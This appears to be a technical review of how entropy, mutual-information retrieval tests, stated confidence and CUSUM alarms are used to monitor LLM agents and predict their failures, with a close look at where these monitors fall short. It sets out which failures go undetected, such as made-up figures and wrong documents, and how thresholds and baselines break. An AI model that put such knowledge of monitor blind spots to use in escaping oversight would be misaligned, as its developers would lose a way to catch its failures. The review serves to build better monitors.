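|---|---|---|
| **High within-input entropy** | Diverse reasoning | Template collapse |
| **Low within-input entropy** | Compressed reasoning | Low-entropy collapse |

Within-input entropy distinguishes the rows of this table but not the columns. Template collapse has the same high entropy as diverse reasoning. Compressed reasoning, in which the model gives each input a fixed but appropriate response, has the same low entropy as complete degeneration.

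Suppose an agent faces two equally common inputs and has four templates for its reasoning. A broken agent picks each template a quarter of the time, whatever the input. Its within-input entropy and total entropy are both 2 bits, so the mutual information between input and template is zero. A sound agent uses templates 1 and 2 equally for the first input and templates 3 and 4 equally for the second. Its total entropy is still 2 bits, but its within-input entropy and mutual information are both 1 bit. A monitor that treats higher within-input entropy as healthier would score the broken agent higher than the sound one.

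If the sound agent gradually turned into the broken one, its within-input entropy would double. An entropy bonus during training could therefore worsen the problem, because it rewards varied outputs for each input without requiring outputs to differ between inputs.

### The retrieval test

Nobody can calculate mutual information exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it by testing how often reasoning can be matched to the prompt that produced it. They sample several pieces of reasoning for each of P prompts, and the model computes the log-probability of each sample after every prompt in the batch. A sample counts as a match if its true prompt gives the highest value. If reasoning no longer depends on the input, the share of matches falls to about 1/P, which is 1.56% for 64 prompts.

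A second version of the test gives a continuous value. It takes the sample's log-probability under the true prompt and subtracts its log-probability under an equal mixture of all the prompts. In the example, the sound agent gives each of its templates a probability of 1/2 under the right input and 0 under the other, so the mixture probability is 1/4. The difference is log₂(1/2) − log₂(1/4) = 1 bit. For the broken agent, both probabilities are 1/4 and the difference is zero.

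In unfiltered training runs, the mutual information estimate fell before the agents' success rate did, while within-input entropy remained high. Checking the output format didn't reveal the problem either, since some runs with low mutual information had almost perfectly valid formatting.

Across runs with different training settings, the best mutual-information estimate had a rank correlation of +0.39 with final performance, while the correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in the performance ranking that each measure accounts for, which is only about 15% for mutual information and 1% to 2% for entropy. The 0.39 is probably somewhat too high, because it is the best result from a family of related estimates. The entropy correlations are too close to zero for their negative sign to mean much.

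High mutual information doesn't guarantee good reasoning. An agent that copies the board into its reasoning and then makes a careless move would easily pass the retrieval test. So would an agent that misreads each board differently, as long as it misreads the same board the same way every time. Low mutual information can be harmless. In the slot-machine game, the same choice is always right, so the reasoning doesn't have to vary with the input.

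### Low reward variance as a cause

Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to prompts on which every attempt earns nearly the same reward, so the model learns little from the rewards. The training objective also contains regularisation terms that don't depend on the rewards, such as the entropy bonus and a penalty for moving too far from the original model. These terms still act on every prompt, and the theory is that they gradually erase the differences between the model's responses to different inputs.

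The researchers prove that the reward-driven part of the update is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards. Their measurements agreed with this. The reward-driven part grew with reward variance, while the regularisation part stayed about the same. They also divided Sokoban prompts into four groups by reward variance and trained a separate model on each group.

| Reward variance of training prompts | Success rate | Mutual-information estimate | Entropy |
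|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest quarter | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Success roughly halved between the top two groups and the bottom two. Entropy was nearly as high in the lowest group as in the highest, so it would have barely helped distinguish the better models from the worse ones.

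This experiment is good evidence that reward variance matters, but the role of regularisation is less certain. If regularisation erases differences between inputs, weakening it should help preserve them. But when the researchers varied the strength of the regularisation terms, entropy changed much more than mutual information. In another comparison, runs that used regularisation to stabilise training kept their mutual information, while the baseline lost it.

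The proposed remedy ranks the prompts in each batch by reward variance and trains on only as many of the top ones as it takes to reach 90% of the total variance. If eight prompts have variances of 6, 5, 3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the total is 15 and the first three add up to 14, so training uses only those three. For Qwen2.5-3B trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the filter raised the peak success rate on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9% and the average over four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. But with GRPO, success on Frozen Lake fell by three points. The filter also lost its advantage when the game's outcomes were mostly random, because luck then produced much of the variance.

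In tests of different filters on Sokoban, both measures tracked success only loosely. The first two rows below use the reward-variance filter, with different rules for how many prompts to keep.

| Prompts kept | Peak success rate | Retrieval accuracy | Entropy | Success later fell below 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those with 90% of the total variance | 38% | 84% | 1.64 | No |
| Those with at least a fifth of the highest variance | 45% | 36% | 3.01 | No |
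| Selected by response length | 16% | 91% | 1.65 | Yes |
| All | 17% | 54% | 2.76 | Yes |

The run with the highest retrieval accuracy had the lowest success rate, and the run with the lowest accuracy had the highest success rate. Entropy was almost identical in a stable run and one that collapsed. The researchers took both measurements when success peaked, so later measurements might have distinguished the runs better. Even so, neither measure was enough by itself to judge a model.

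### What a runtime version would need

The published test compares many inputs in a training batch, but a deployed agent usually works on one task at a time. A runtime version would therefore need saved contexts from other runs. After each turn, the monitor would compute how likely the agent's reasoning was under its real context and under, say, seven saved ones.

This requires more access than ordinary entropy monitoring does. The monitor has to score the same text after prompts that didn't produce it, so log-probabilities for the agent's own output are not enough. With an open-weight model, this is straightforward. A 50-turn run would need 350 extra scoring passes, but scoring existing text is faster than generating it, and the software could store its calculations for the saved contexts. If a provider doesn't allow such scoring, a second model could read the reasoning and choose which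 of eight observations it refers to. Developers would have to validate this different test separately.

A single turn is weak evidence, since an agent with completely generic reasoning would match its true context one time in eight by chance. Over ten turns, it would average 1.25 matches. If the monitor raised an alarm at fewer than five matches, it would miss such an agent less than 0.5% of the time, assuming independent turns. How often the monitor would interrupt sound agents depends on their normal match rate, which developers would have to measure for each kind of task.

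Choosing the saved contexts would probably be the hardest part. If they come from unrelated tasks, generic reasoning would pass the test just by mentioning the right file name. If they are too similar to the current one, a sound agent should reason much the same way about all of them and would often fail. The best comparisons would be situations of the same type that call for different actions, such as two Sokoban boards with the boxes in different places. Removing text that the agent copied from its observations would also make the test harder to pass without using the input.

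Template collapse arises during training, so it affects a model's behaviour across many runs. Developers could therefore check for it before deployment, and again after each model update, by running the original test on a fixed set of 64 saved situations. A runtime test would still be useful for an agent that starts well but stops responding to new observations late in a long run. *RAGEN-2* doesn't test this case. Its correlations also compare whole training runs, so they can't show how well mutual information would separate one model's failed runs from its successful ones.

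## How early uncertainty predicts that an agent will fail

A monitor can detect a failure once a run is over, or predict it while there is still time to act. Detection is enough when a second attempt takes little time or compute and the first did no harm, as when a research agent hands in a doubtful answer that nobody has used yet. With a prediction, the monitor could also stop the agent before it wastes the remaining steps or deletes something. A score that detects failures well can still be useless for predicting them, because much of the evidence appears only at the end.

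### From step scores to a run score

Suppose the five actions in a run have entropies of 0.2, 0.2, 1.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The mean is 0.42, the maximum is 1.4 and the last value is 0.1. The maximum is the best guide to the outcome if the third action was a mistake that the agent never noticed, but the last value is a better guide if the agent corrected it. The maximum also tends to rise with the length of a run, because each extra action is another chance of a high value.

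Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, combine several signals in a way that emphasises the worst moments. Each step's risk is the largest of four weighted values: the surprise of its content words, its similarity to the agent's recent messages, the mismatch between an action and its result, and the mismatch between the agent's message and the user's reply. The score for the run is

(1 − w) × (average risk of the riskiest steps) + w × (highest risk)

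where w is between 0 and 1. On simulated customer-service tasks, this had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.81 for three commercial models, compared with 0.47 to 0.65 for entropy.

### Uncertainty inherited from earlier steps

*UProp*, introduced earlier, adds the uncertainty that a step inherits from previous decisions. If y_t is the decision at step t, its total uncertainty is

H(y_t) = H(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}) + I(y_t; y_1, …, y_{t−1})

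The first term is the step's uncertainty once the earlier decisions are fixed. The second is the mutual information between the step's decision and the earlier ones. In the example with two databases, the first term is 0 and the second is 1 bit. If the agent also chose at random between two queries for the database it had picked, each term would be 1 bit.

Duan and colleagues estimate the second term from ten sampled decisions at each step, because calculating it exactly would mean exploring every path the agent might have taken. They compare these decisions as strings, so two wordings of the same search can inflate the estimated uncertainty.

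On operating-system tasks, leaving out inherited uncertainty lowered AUROC by 4.4 to 6.7 percentage points, and leaving out the steps' own uncertainty lowered it by 1.1 to 7.4. *From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer open models on customer-service, terminal and general-assistant tasks, and the benefit looks smaller there. *UProp*'s average AUROC was higher than entropy's for every model, but by only 0.3 to 7.5 percentage points. All these figures are for complete runs, so they don't show that inherited uncertainty gives an earlier warning.

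### Half of a research run

*Last Step Matters* (Li et al., August 2026) is the most direct test of whether uncertainty predicts failure. Five open-weight models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, each attempted 646 questions eight times, for about 26,000 runs. The questions came from BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web; BrowseComp-zh, its Chinese counterpart; and Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions. The agents could search the web and read pages, with at most 80 tool calls per run, and they stated their confidence from 0 to 100 with each call.

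To test early prediction, the researchers took runs with at least 11 steps, cut them off at every tenth of their length, and scored only what came before the cut. No measure had a mean AUROC above 0.60 halfway through, and all were still below 0.70 at 90% of the run. At completion, the AUROC for stated confidence jumped to 0.85. Combining measures didn't help earlier in the run, and using the lowest confidence so far instead of the latest value raised the halfway AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.62.

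Token entropy was weaker even at completion. Taking the maximum was most often the best of the six ways to combine its step values, with an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.75 across the 15 model-benchmark pairs. The table averages the completed-run results over the three benchmarks.

| Model | Mean entropy | Maximum entropy | Last-step entropy | Last stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
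| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

DeepSeek-V3.2's failed runs usually had lower mean entropy than its successful ones, so an alarm for high mean entropy would do worse than guessing. The failed runs also tended to contain both the lowest and the highest single-step entropy values. This would be expected if they were simply longer, but the study doesn't report run length by outcome.

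Discrete semantic entropy, which counts answers, predicted failure better than the version that weights them by probability. For Qwen3.5-122B, AUROC on the three benchmarks was 0.78 to 0.84 for the discrete version and 0.69 to 0.75 for the weighted one. For GLM-4.7, the ranges were 0.82 to 0.84 and 0.54 to 0.75. On Humanity's Last Exam, the discrete version even beat stated confidence for both models. But it can't give a warning during a run, because it needs all eight runs to finish first.

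The weak early results do not seem to come from the wording of the confidence question. In the main prompt, Li and colleagues asked how likely the next tool call was to return useful information. They found the same pattern with two prompts about how likely the final answer was to be right, which they tested using one model and two of the benchmarks.

The difference between halfway and the end is large in practice. The last column of this table is a rough calculation from the study's averages, including its average failure rate of 62%.

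| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Alarms that were right | Successful runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence below 80, halfway | 62% | 68% | 48% |
| Confidence below 90, halfway | 96% | 64% | 88% |
| Confidence below 80, at the end | 46% | 95% | 4% |
| Confidence below 90, at the end | 76% | 88% | 17% |

### Abandoned lines of search

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which agents often give up one line of search and start another. In one of their examples, the question describes a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for ones with a Nobel laureate among their pupils, and its confidence fell from 70 to 60. Its fourth search, with a confidence of 55, combined the clues and led to the right man, Francis L. Bartels. Confidence then rose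 to 95. An alarm that stopped the agent when its confidence fell below 60 would have ended this run at the fourth search.

The researchers counted switches by looking for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, 70% of BrowseComp-zh runs and 37% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam. Before the last switch, the correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 for every model and benchmark. Five steps after the switch, it was between 0.3 and 0.5.

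This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. Nobody can know during a run which switch will be the last. The steps after it are also the closest to the answer, so confidence might become informative there just because the agent has nearly finished. An agent that has found the answer also has no reason to switch again, so success may end the switching rather than result from its ending.

On 200 hand-labelled BrowseComp runs by GLM-4.7, almost every switch the keyword detector reported was real, but it missed about a quarter of all real switches. It would undercount switches by models that change direction without saying so, or that say so in words it doesn't look for.

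### Hard tasks and bad runs

Even the 0.85 at completion may partly reflect how hard the questions are. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two coding tasks. An agent solved the first in nine of ten attempts and the second in one of ten. A predictor that assigns a failure risk of 0.1 to every run of the first task and 0.9 to every run of the second has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Yet it uses no information from the runs themselves, so it can't distinguish failed from successful attempts at the same task.

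In their datasets, more than 99.9% of the pairs used to calculate an ordinary AUROC compared runs of different tasks or models. *Last Step Matters* has eight runs for each of 157 to 289 questions, so less than 1% of pairs can share a question. But Li and colleagues sorted GLM-4.7's BrowseComp questions into hard, medium and easy groups. Within these groups, confidence five steps after the last switch had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.82, so late confidence reflects more than difficulty. Confidence immediately before the switch had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.57.

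When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only runs of the same task by the same model, early prediction fell almost to chance. After the first few turns, most AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.55, whether the predictor used the agent's behaviour or its internal activations. For coding runs by Llama 3 models, the AUROC rose to 0.60 after ten turns and 0.65 after twenty. For Qwen3-Coder, a stronger model, it stayed at about 0.50. Across 17 models on a third dataset, the failures of more capable models were harder to predict.

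They didn't test token entropy, and their activation probes looked at a single token at a time, so they could have missed a gradual drift in entropy. But their results make it less likely that ordinary runs contain a strong early signal. They also found that measuring progress as a percentage can inflate a predictor's score, because the percentage reveals information about the run's final length. One monitor scored 0.63 at 25% of the run but only 0.57 at a fixed turn where it had seen about as much. The halfway figures in *Last Step Matters* could be slightly too high for the same reason.

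### Terminal tasks

Li and colleagues ran three of their models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and found that stated confidence was more informative in the middle of a task.

| Model | 20% of the run | 50% | 70% | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

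Their explanation is that commands leave lasting changes. A research agent can simply abandon a useless search, but an agent that has overwritten a configuration file must repair it or work with the result. For agents that run commands, early trouble should therefore predict the outcome better, and changes of direction should be rarer. The detector found switches in half of the TerminalBench runs, averaging 2.1 per run, compared with 8.5 on BrowseComp.

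The table gives some reason to doubt that the signal comes from damage building up during the run. Such a signal should grow over time, but AUROC changed little between 20% and 70% of the run. AUROC would be similarly flat if the model's confidence reflected the difficulty of the task from the start. Comparing confidence across runs of the same terminal task would help separate the two explanations.

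### Earlier signals in behaviour

*Last Step Matters* counts a run as failed if the final answer is wrong. It doesn't separate loops or meltdowns from other failures, such as confident wrong answers, so its results neither confirm nor contradict the reported fall in action entropy before terminal agents start to loop.

In a small experiment by Li and colleagues, repeated unsuccessful searches gave an earlier sign of failure than stated confidence did. A second model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp runs and looked for these repetitions. Halfway through the runs, its judgements had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for stated confidence. Confidence was the better predictor only at the end, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81.

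Ma and colleagues found something similar in runs with low entropy. Their method links each step to the earlier steps that it repeats, continues or responds to, and passes uncertainty along these links. Among MiniMax-M2.7's lowest-entropy runs on general-assistant tasks, the method separated failures from successes with an AUROC of about 0.85, compared with about 0.5 for scores based on token probabilities. Many confident failures could apparently be detected from what the agent did.

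Tayebati and colleagues report that, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on retail tasks, *TRACER* flagged 97% of failed runs within the first 20% of their length. This figure counts only failed runs, so an alarm that went off at the first step of every run would score 100%. They gave no false-alarm rate, but we can estimate a minimum from *TRACER*'s AUROC, which was 0.67 on these tasks. AUROC can't be smaller than the share of failed runs flagged times the share of successful runs not flagged. If *TRACER*'s early scores rank runs no better than an AUROC of 0.67, catching 97% of failures means also flagging at least 31% of successful runs.

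Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) do control false alarms in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*. They trained a small language model to read the task description and the last eight steps of a coding run, and to raise an alarm only after step 20. One of their baselines was an adapted version of *AgentStop* (2026), a classifier whose most important features are usually the lowest token log-probabilities at each step. The table gives the share of Qwen3.6-27B's failures that each method caught.

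| Method | At a 5% false-alarm rate | At a 25% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text monitor | 30.5% | 68.3% |
| Adapted *AgentStop* | 21.0% | 54.5% |
| Step count alone | 19.8% | 50.9% |

Adding token probabilities, token counts and repetition to the step count improved failure prediction only a little. The text monitor did clearly better, but task difficulty probably explains part of its success, since it still caught 22.8% of failures at the 5% rate without the recent steps.

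Some early signals detect a mistake soon after it has happened. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) labelled a failing run as sound until the first serious error that the agent never corrected. For GPT-5.2 on live websites, features such as repetition, error messages and disagreement between sampled actions identified the part from that error onward with an AUROC of 0.75, about the same as a method based on token probabilities. An alarm just after the mistake could still save most of a run.

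### Interrupting or restarting

Li and colleagues compared two existing ways to act on an agent's stated confidence. One interrupts the run whenever confidence falls below 80 and has the agent reflect and replan. The other lets the run finish. If the final confidence is below 90, it restarts the task and tells the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong, allowing up to ten attempts. For a similar number of steps, restarting was more accurate for both models tested on all three research benchmarks.

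The timing of the signal is a plausible reason, but the methods differ in other ways. A restart clears the history, including any false lead the agent was following, while reflection keeps it in context. Restarting the agent halfway through when its confidence was low would have been a cleaner comparison.

Restarting an agent mid-run can work when the restart preserves something useful. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6% of coding tasks without intervention. With alarms set to a 25% false-alarm rate, it solved 66.8% when restarted from nothing and 71.8% when restarted with its old code edits, which it could inspect and discard. The second method used 44% more tokens than running each task once. Research agents have fewer edits to lose, which may be one reason starting again suits them.

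An early alarm must be very accurate to be useful for saving computation. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded coding runs under a fixed token budget, stopped those that a simulated monitor flagged after five turns, and used the saved tokens for other attempts. This solved more tasks only when the monitor's within-task AUROC was at least about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. Choosing tasks by their expected difficulty helped far more than stopping runs with a real monitor.

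The starting point of a new attempt also matters. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted coding agents from intermediate points of 107 failed runs and estimated the chance of success from each. Restarting at the point chosen from these estimates raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at the step an AI judge marked as the first mistake lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08. Finding the better point took many reruns, more than a live monitor could do, and nobody has yet shown that a change in entropy would locate it.

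## Building an alarm that works in practice

An entropy alarm has six parts: a signal, a baseline of normal values, a window of recent steps, a rule for detecting change, a threshold and a response. The signal is the first obstacle, because developers can no longer get token probabilities from several leading models.

### Who can still measure entropy

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't support log-probabilities or a custom temperature, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lets developers request log-probabilities from the GPT-6 family only if they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. An agent built on these models can therefore have reasoning or an entropy signal, but not both.

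Even a model that supports log-probabilities may return too few to calculate entropy. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers tested models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. Some requests returned a value only for the chosen token, and requests for two or more alternatives caused a server error on several models. The chosen token's log-probability measures how surprising that token was, but calculating entropy also requires the probabilities of the alternatives.

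Google has also withdrawn access to log-probabilities. Dong (2025) announced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. Developers later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests to Gemini 3 preview models had started failing the day they posted. J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug, and was told on Google's forum that Gemini 3 models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities.

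An alarm can therefore lose its signal suddenly. The monitor should report missing data as a separate fault, because recording missing values as zero would set off a low-entropy alarm on every run. Developers who run open-weight models themselves don't risk losing the signal this way. Everyone else can still count repeated calls, compute tool-call entropy or compare sampled actions if the signal disappears.

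### What a short list does to the estimate

Providers that do return log-probabilities usually limit them to the top few tokens, often 20 at most. There are three common ways to handle the missing tokens. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) leaves them out of the entropy sum, *AlphaDiana* rescales the listed probabilities to add up to one, and *Certain but not Probable?* assigns the remaining probability to a single catch-all token.

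Suppose one token has a probability of 0.5 and 50 others have 0.01 each. The true entropy is 3.82 bits.

| Method | Top 5 tokens | Top 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the rest | 0.77 bits | 1.76 bits |
| Rescale the list | 0.53 bits | 2.02 bits |
| Add a catch-all token | 1.28 bits | 2.29 bits |

All six estimates are far too low, because half of the probability is spread over many unlikely tokens. When one token has nearly all the probability, truncation leaves little out and the methods almost agree. Truncation is therefore a bigger problem for an alarm triggered by high entropy than for one triggered by low entropy. Most tokens in ordinary text are close to certain, which may be why Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found little difference between using 20 tokens and the full vocabulary. The baseline has to use the same method and number of tokens as the alarm.

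### A baseline from healthy runs

The baseline should come from successful runs of the same model on the same kind of task, with the same temperature, prompt and tools. Reinforcement learning lowers normal entropy by different amounts in different models. Temperature changes the measured entropy directly if the monitor uses the probabilities after scaling, and it also changes what the agent writes. A new prompt can also change entropy, for example by asking for a fixed JSON format instead of free text. Each action then contains more brackets and field names that the model is almost certain of, so average entropy falls.

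Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested a monitor that learns a baseline from healthy runs alone and flags departures from it. When the baseline came from a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.527 on Llama-3.1-8B runs with matching tasks and tools, and it raised alarms on 75% of the healthy Llama runs. With a baseline from Llama's own runs, AUROC rose to 0.885.

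A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI regularly replaces the model behind the name chat-latest, most recently in October 2026. In September it fixed an image-processing fault in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and recommended that developers who use images rerun their evaluations. Developers would also need to remeasure an entropy baseline after changes like these. A sudden jump in the share of runs that set off the alarm suggests that the baseline is out of date, since a change in the model is often more likely than many runs failing at once.

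### Adding up small changes

A single step's entropy is too noisy to act on, so a monitor has to combine several steps. The simplest way is to average over a window, but the developer has to fix the window's length in advance. A short window reacts quickly, but one odd step can easily distort the average, while a long window may fill up only after the damage is done.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from industrial quality control that avoids a fixed window. It keeps a running total of evidence that something has changed:

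S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − κ)

Here z_t is the number of standard deviations by which step t departs from the baseline in the direction of interest. Subtracting the allowance κ at every step keeps ordinary variation from building up, and the running total never falls below zero. The alarm goes off when the total passes a threshold.

Suppose healthy actions have an average entropy of 0.40 bits with a standard deviation of 0.10. The developer wants to detect a fall in entropy and sets κ to 0.5 and the threshold to 3.

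| Step | Entropy (bits) | z | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.43 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 0.27 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 0.29 | 1.1 | 3.2 (alarm) |

The lowest value, at step 2, has almost no lasting effect because entropy recovers immediately. The later values are less extreme, but they stay low for five steps and set off the alarm. A rule that required a single value two standard deviations below normal would never have triggered.

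A two-sided alarm must also detect rises, and a second running total with the sign of z reversed would do this. Dubey's monitor handles both directions together. A small network predicts the next step's measurements from the earlier ones, and the monitor squares the prediction error, so unexpectedly low and high values both count.

CUSUM works best when a failure lasts long enough for evidence to accumulate. In Dubey's experiments with deliberately introduced faults, the CUSUM monitor's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher than a simpler memoryless detector's when at least nine steps followed the fault, but only 9 points higher when three or fewer did. On AFTraj-2K, a set of agent runs from another research group, 61% of failures ended within three steps of their onset. The monitor ranked those runs fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745, but caught only 4.8% of the failures when the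 false-alarm rate was limited to 5%.

### What the false-alarm budget counts

Dubey takes the highest running total from each healthy validation run and sets the threshold so that only 5% of those peaks exceed it. With 100 healthy runs, five would set off the alarm. This false-alarm rate is per run rather than per step, which is more useful to anyone who has to deal with the alarms. The rate holds only if later runs are about as long as the validation runs.

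Setting such a threshold also takes a fair number of healthy runs. Dubey accepts a baseline of as few as 15. With that many, even a threshold set at the highest peak among them would have an expected false-alarm rate of one in 16, or about 6%, for a new run of the same kind.

The best-known figures from *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) are a detection rate of 71% at a 5% budget and an AUROC of 0.872. According to the paper, they come from a simulation in which a program generated the measurements without running a language model, although the abstract on Hugging Face presents them as results from 2,823 agent runs. Dubey designed how each type of failure would show up in the simulated data, so the figures measure how well the monitor recovers a known pattern. On real agent runs at low temperature, the monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 11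 of 63 sound runs (17%).

The practical difference is large when most runs succeed. If one run in ten fails, 1,000 runs contain 100 failures and 900 successes. The simulated monitor would catch 71 of the failures and wrongly flag 45 of the successes, so 61% of its alarms would be correct. The table shows the same calculation for both results and for a lower failure rate.

| Result | Alarms that are right if 1 run in 10 fails | If 1 run in 50 fails |
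|---|---|---|
| Simulation: 71% caught, 5% false alarms | 61% | 22% |
| Real agents: 54% caught, 17% false alarms | 26% | 6% |

If the 5% false-alarm budget applied to each step instead of to each run, and errors were independent across steps, even the simulated monitor would flag 64% of sound 20-step runs. If one run in ten failed, only 11% of its alarms would then be correct.

### Which failures the monitor caught

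Detection rates also varied greatly with the type of failure. These results cover faults that Dubey introduced into nine sets of agent runs, though not every set contained every fault.

| Fault | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48% to 100% |
| A chain of tool errors | 17% to 100%, and at least 55% in seven of nine sets |
| A sudden change of goal | 66% to 86% in four of five sets |
| A garbled tool result | 5% to 50% |
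| The wrong document | 0% to 20% |

The monitor was good at detecting changes in the agent's behaviour but poor at detecting bad information, because an agent that reads the wrong document may still behave normally. Adding measurements that compare each tool result with the request raised detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58%.

Failures that arose naturally were harder to detect. In 30 runs at temperature 0.9, Dubey found 11 failures: seven runs that ended without an answer, three with made-up figures and one that mixed in unsupported material. The monitor ranked them no better than chance, and it caught only one of the three runs with made-up figures. A five-line program that checked whether the last step contained an answer caught all seven runs that ended without one, with no false alarms. The sample is very small, but it suggests that success on introduced faults may not carry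 over to the failures of a deployed agent.

Token probabilities added almost nothing to the monitor's performance. Its inputs included the text of each step, four summaries of token surprise, and data such as the tool used, errors and delays. When Dubey removed the token surprise summaries in four sets of runs that had them, average AUROC was unchanged to three decimal places. Entropy could still be informative by itself, since the other inputs may contain the same information. But on this evidence, a developer who already records tool results and errors has little reason to choose a model because it provides log-probabilities.

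Direct checks did better than the monitor on the same runs at low temperature. One recomputed the agent's stated total from the tool results, and another checked whether the agent had made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures without flagging any of the 63 sound runs. On 120 new runs, they caught 93% of failures and flagged none of the 64 sound runs, though the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 5%. These checks only work for tasks with a known list of steps and an answer that a program can recompute, which rules out most open-ended research.

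### Judging a category instead of a run

Entropy Sentinel is designed for teams that want to know whether a model has become worse at a category of task, such as chemistry questions or refund requests, but don't need to stop individual runs. It reduces each response's entropy values to a few statistics, such as the maximum and the spread, and a small classifier uses these to estimate the probability that the response is correct. The average of these estimates is the predicted accuracy for the category.

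Averages are easier to get right than individual estimates because individual errors can cancel out. If each estimate is typically off by 0.4 and the errors are independent, the average over 400 responses will typically be off by only 0.02. But an accurate average doesn't show which responses to distrust. If a classifier gave every response in a category a 0.7 probability of being correct, and 70% of them were correct, its average would be exactly right, but its scores couldn't distinguish the correct responses from the incorrect ones.

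Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested nine open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten sets of mathematics and science questions. The error in their estimates of accuracy for each category was almost unrelated to how well their classifier separated individual right and wrong answers, and some estimates were accurate even when that separation was near chance.

In one test, the classifier was trained on one easy set of questions and one very hard set, then used to estimate accuracy on the other eight. The average error was between 3 and 15 percentage points, depending on the model. Errors were larger when both training sets were of medium difficulty, so a developer who can label only a few hundred responses should probably include both easy and very hard questions. Averaging can't remove an error that affects the whole category, such as when the classifier overestimates accuracy on an unfamiliar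 subject.

A simpler method was often at least as good as a classifier using ten statistics. Across all combinations of training sets, counting the responses whose maximum entropy fell below a threshold gave a median error of 8 points, compared with 13 for the classifier. However, the classifier can also learn from graded scores, not just right-or-wrong labels. When it was trained on another model's ratings of real conversations, its predictions for new categories had correlations of up to 0.91 with the actual ratings, but the approach worked for only four of the nine models.

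The study also shows why a developer should test how well response length alone predicts errors before crediting entropy. On competition mathematics, the average surprise per token had an AUROC of only 0.41 for finding GPT-OSS 20B's wrong answers, while the total surprise over the response reached 0.91. The total grows with length, and the study cut responses off at 2,048 tokens, so the total was probably partly detecting long, unfinished answers.

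### Combining signals

*TRACER* adds measures of repetition and mismatch because an agent's token confidence can stay high when it is stuck in a loop. Its repetition score compares each agent message with recent ones, multiplying their similarity in meaning by their overlap in content words. Two messages about different customers' orders may have similar meanings but share fewer words, so they score lower than a true repeat.

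The word comparison ignores numbers, so "Checking order 1041" and "Checking order 1042" share all their content words, and an agent working through a list of orders could appear to be looping. The mismatch score can also cause false alarms. It measures how much an action's text differs from the text of its result, and a correct database call can look quite unlike the record it returns.

In all nine combinations of model and task, Tayebati and colleagues found that taking the largest of the weighted scores at each step gave a higher AUROC than adding them, although the gain ranged from less than one point to more than ten. Taking the largest score prevents three normal signals from hiding one alarming one, but it also gives a healthy run more ways to cross the threshold. If four separate alarms each had an independent 5% false-alarm rate, at least one would go off in about 19% of healthy runs.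 The developer should therefore use healthy runs to set the threshold on the combined score.

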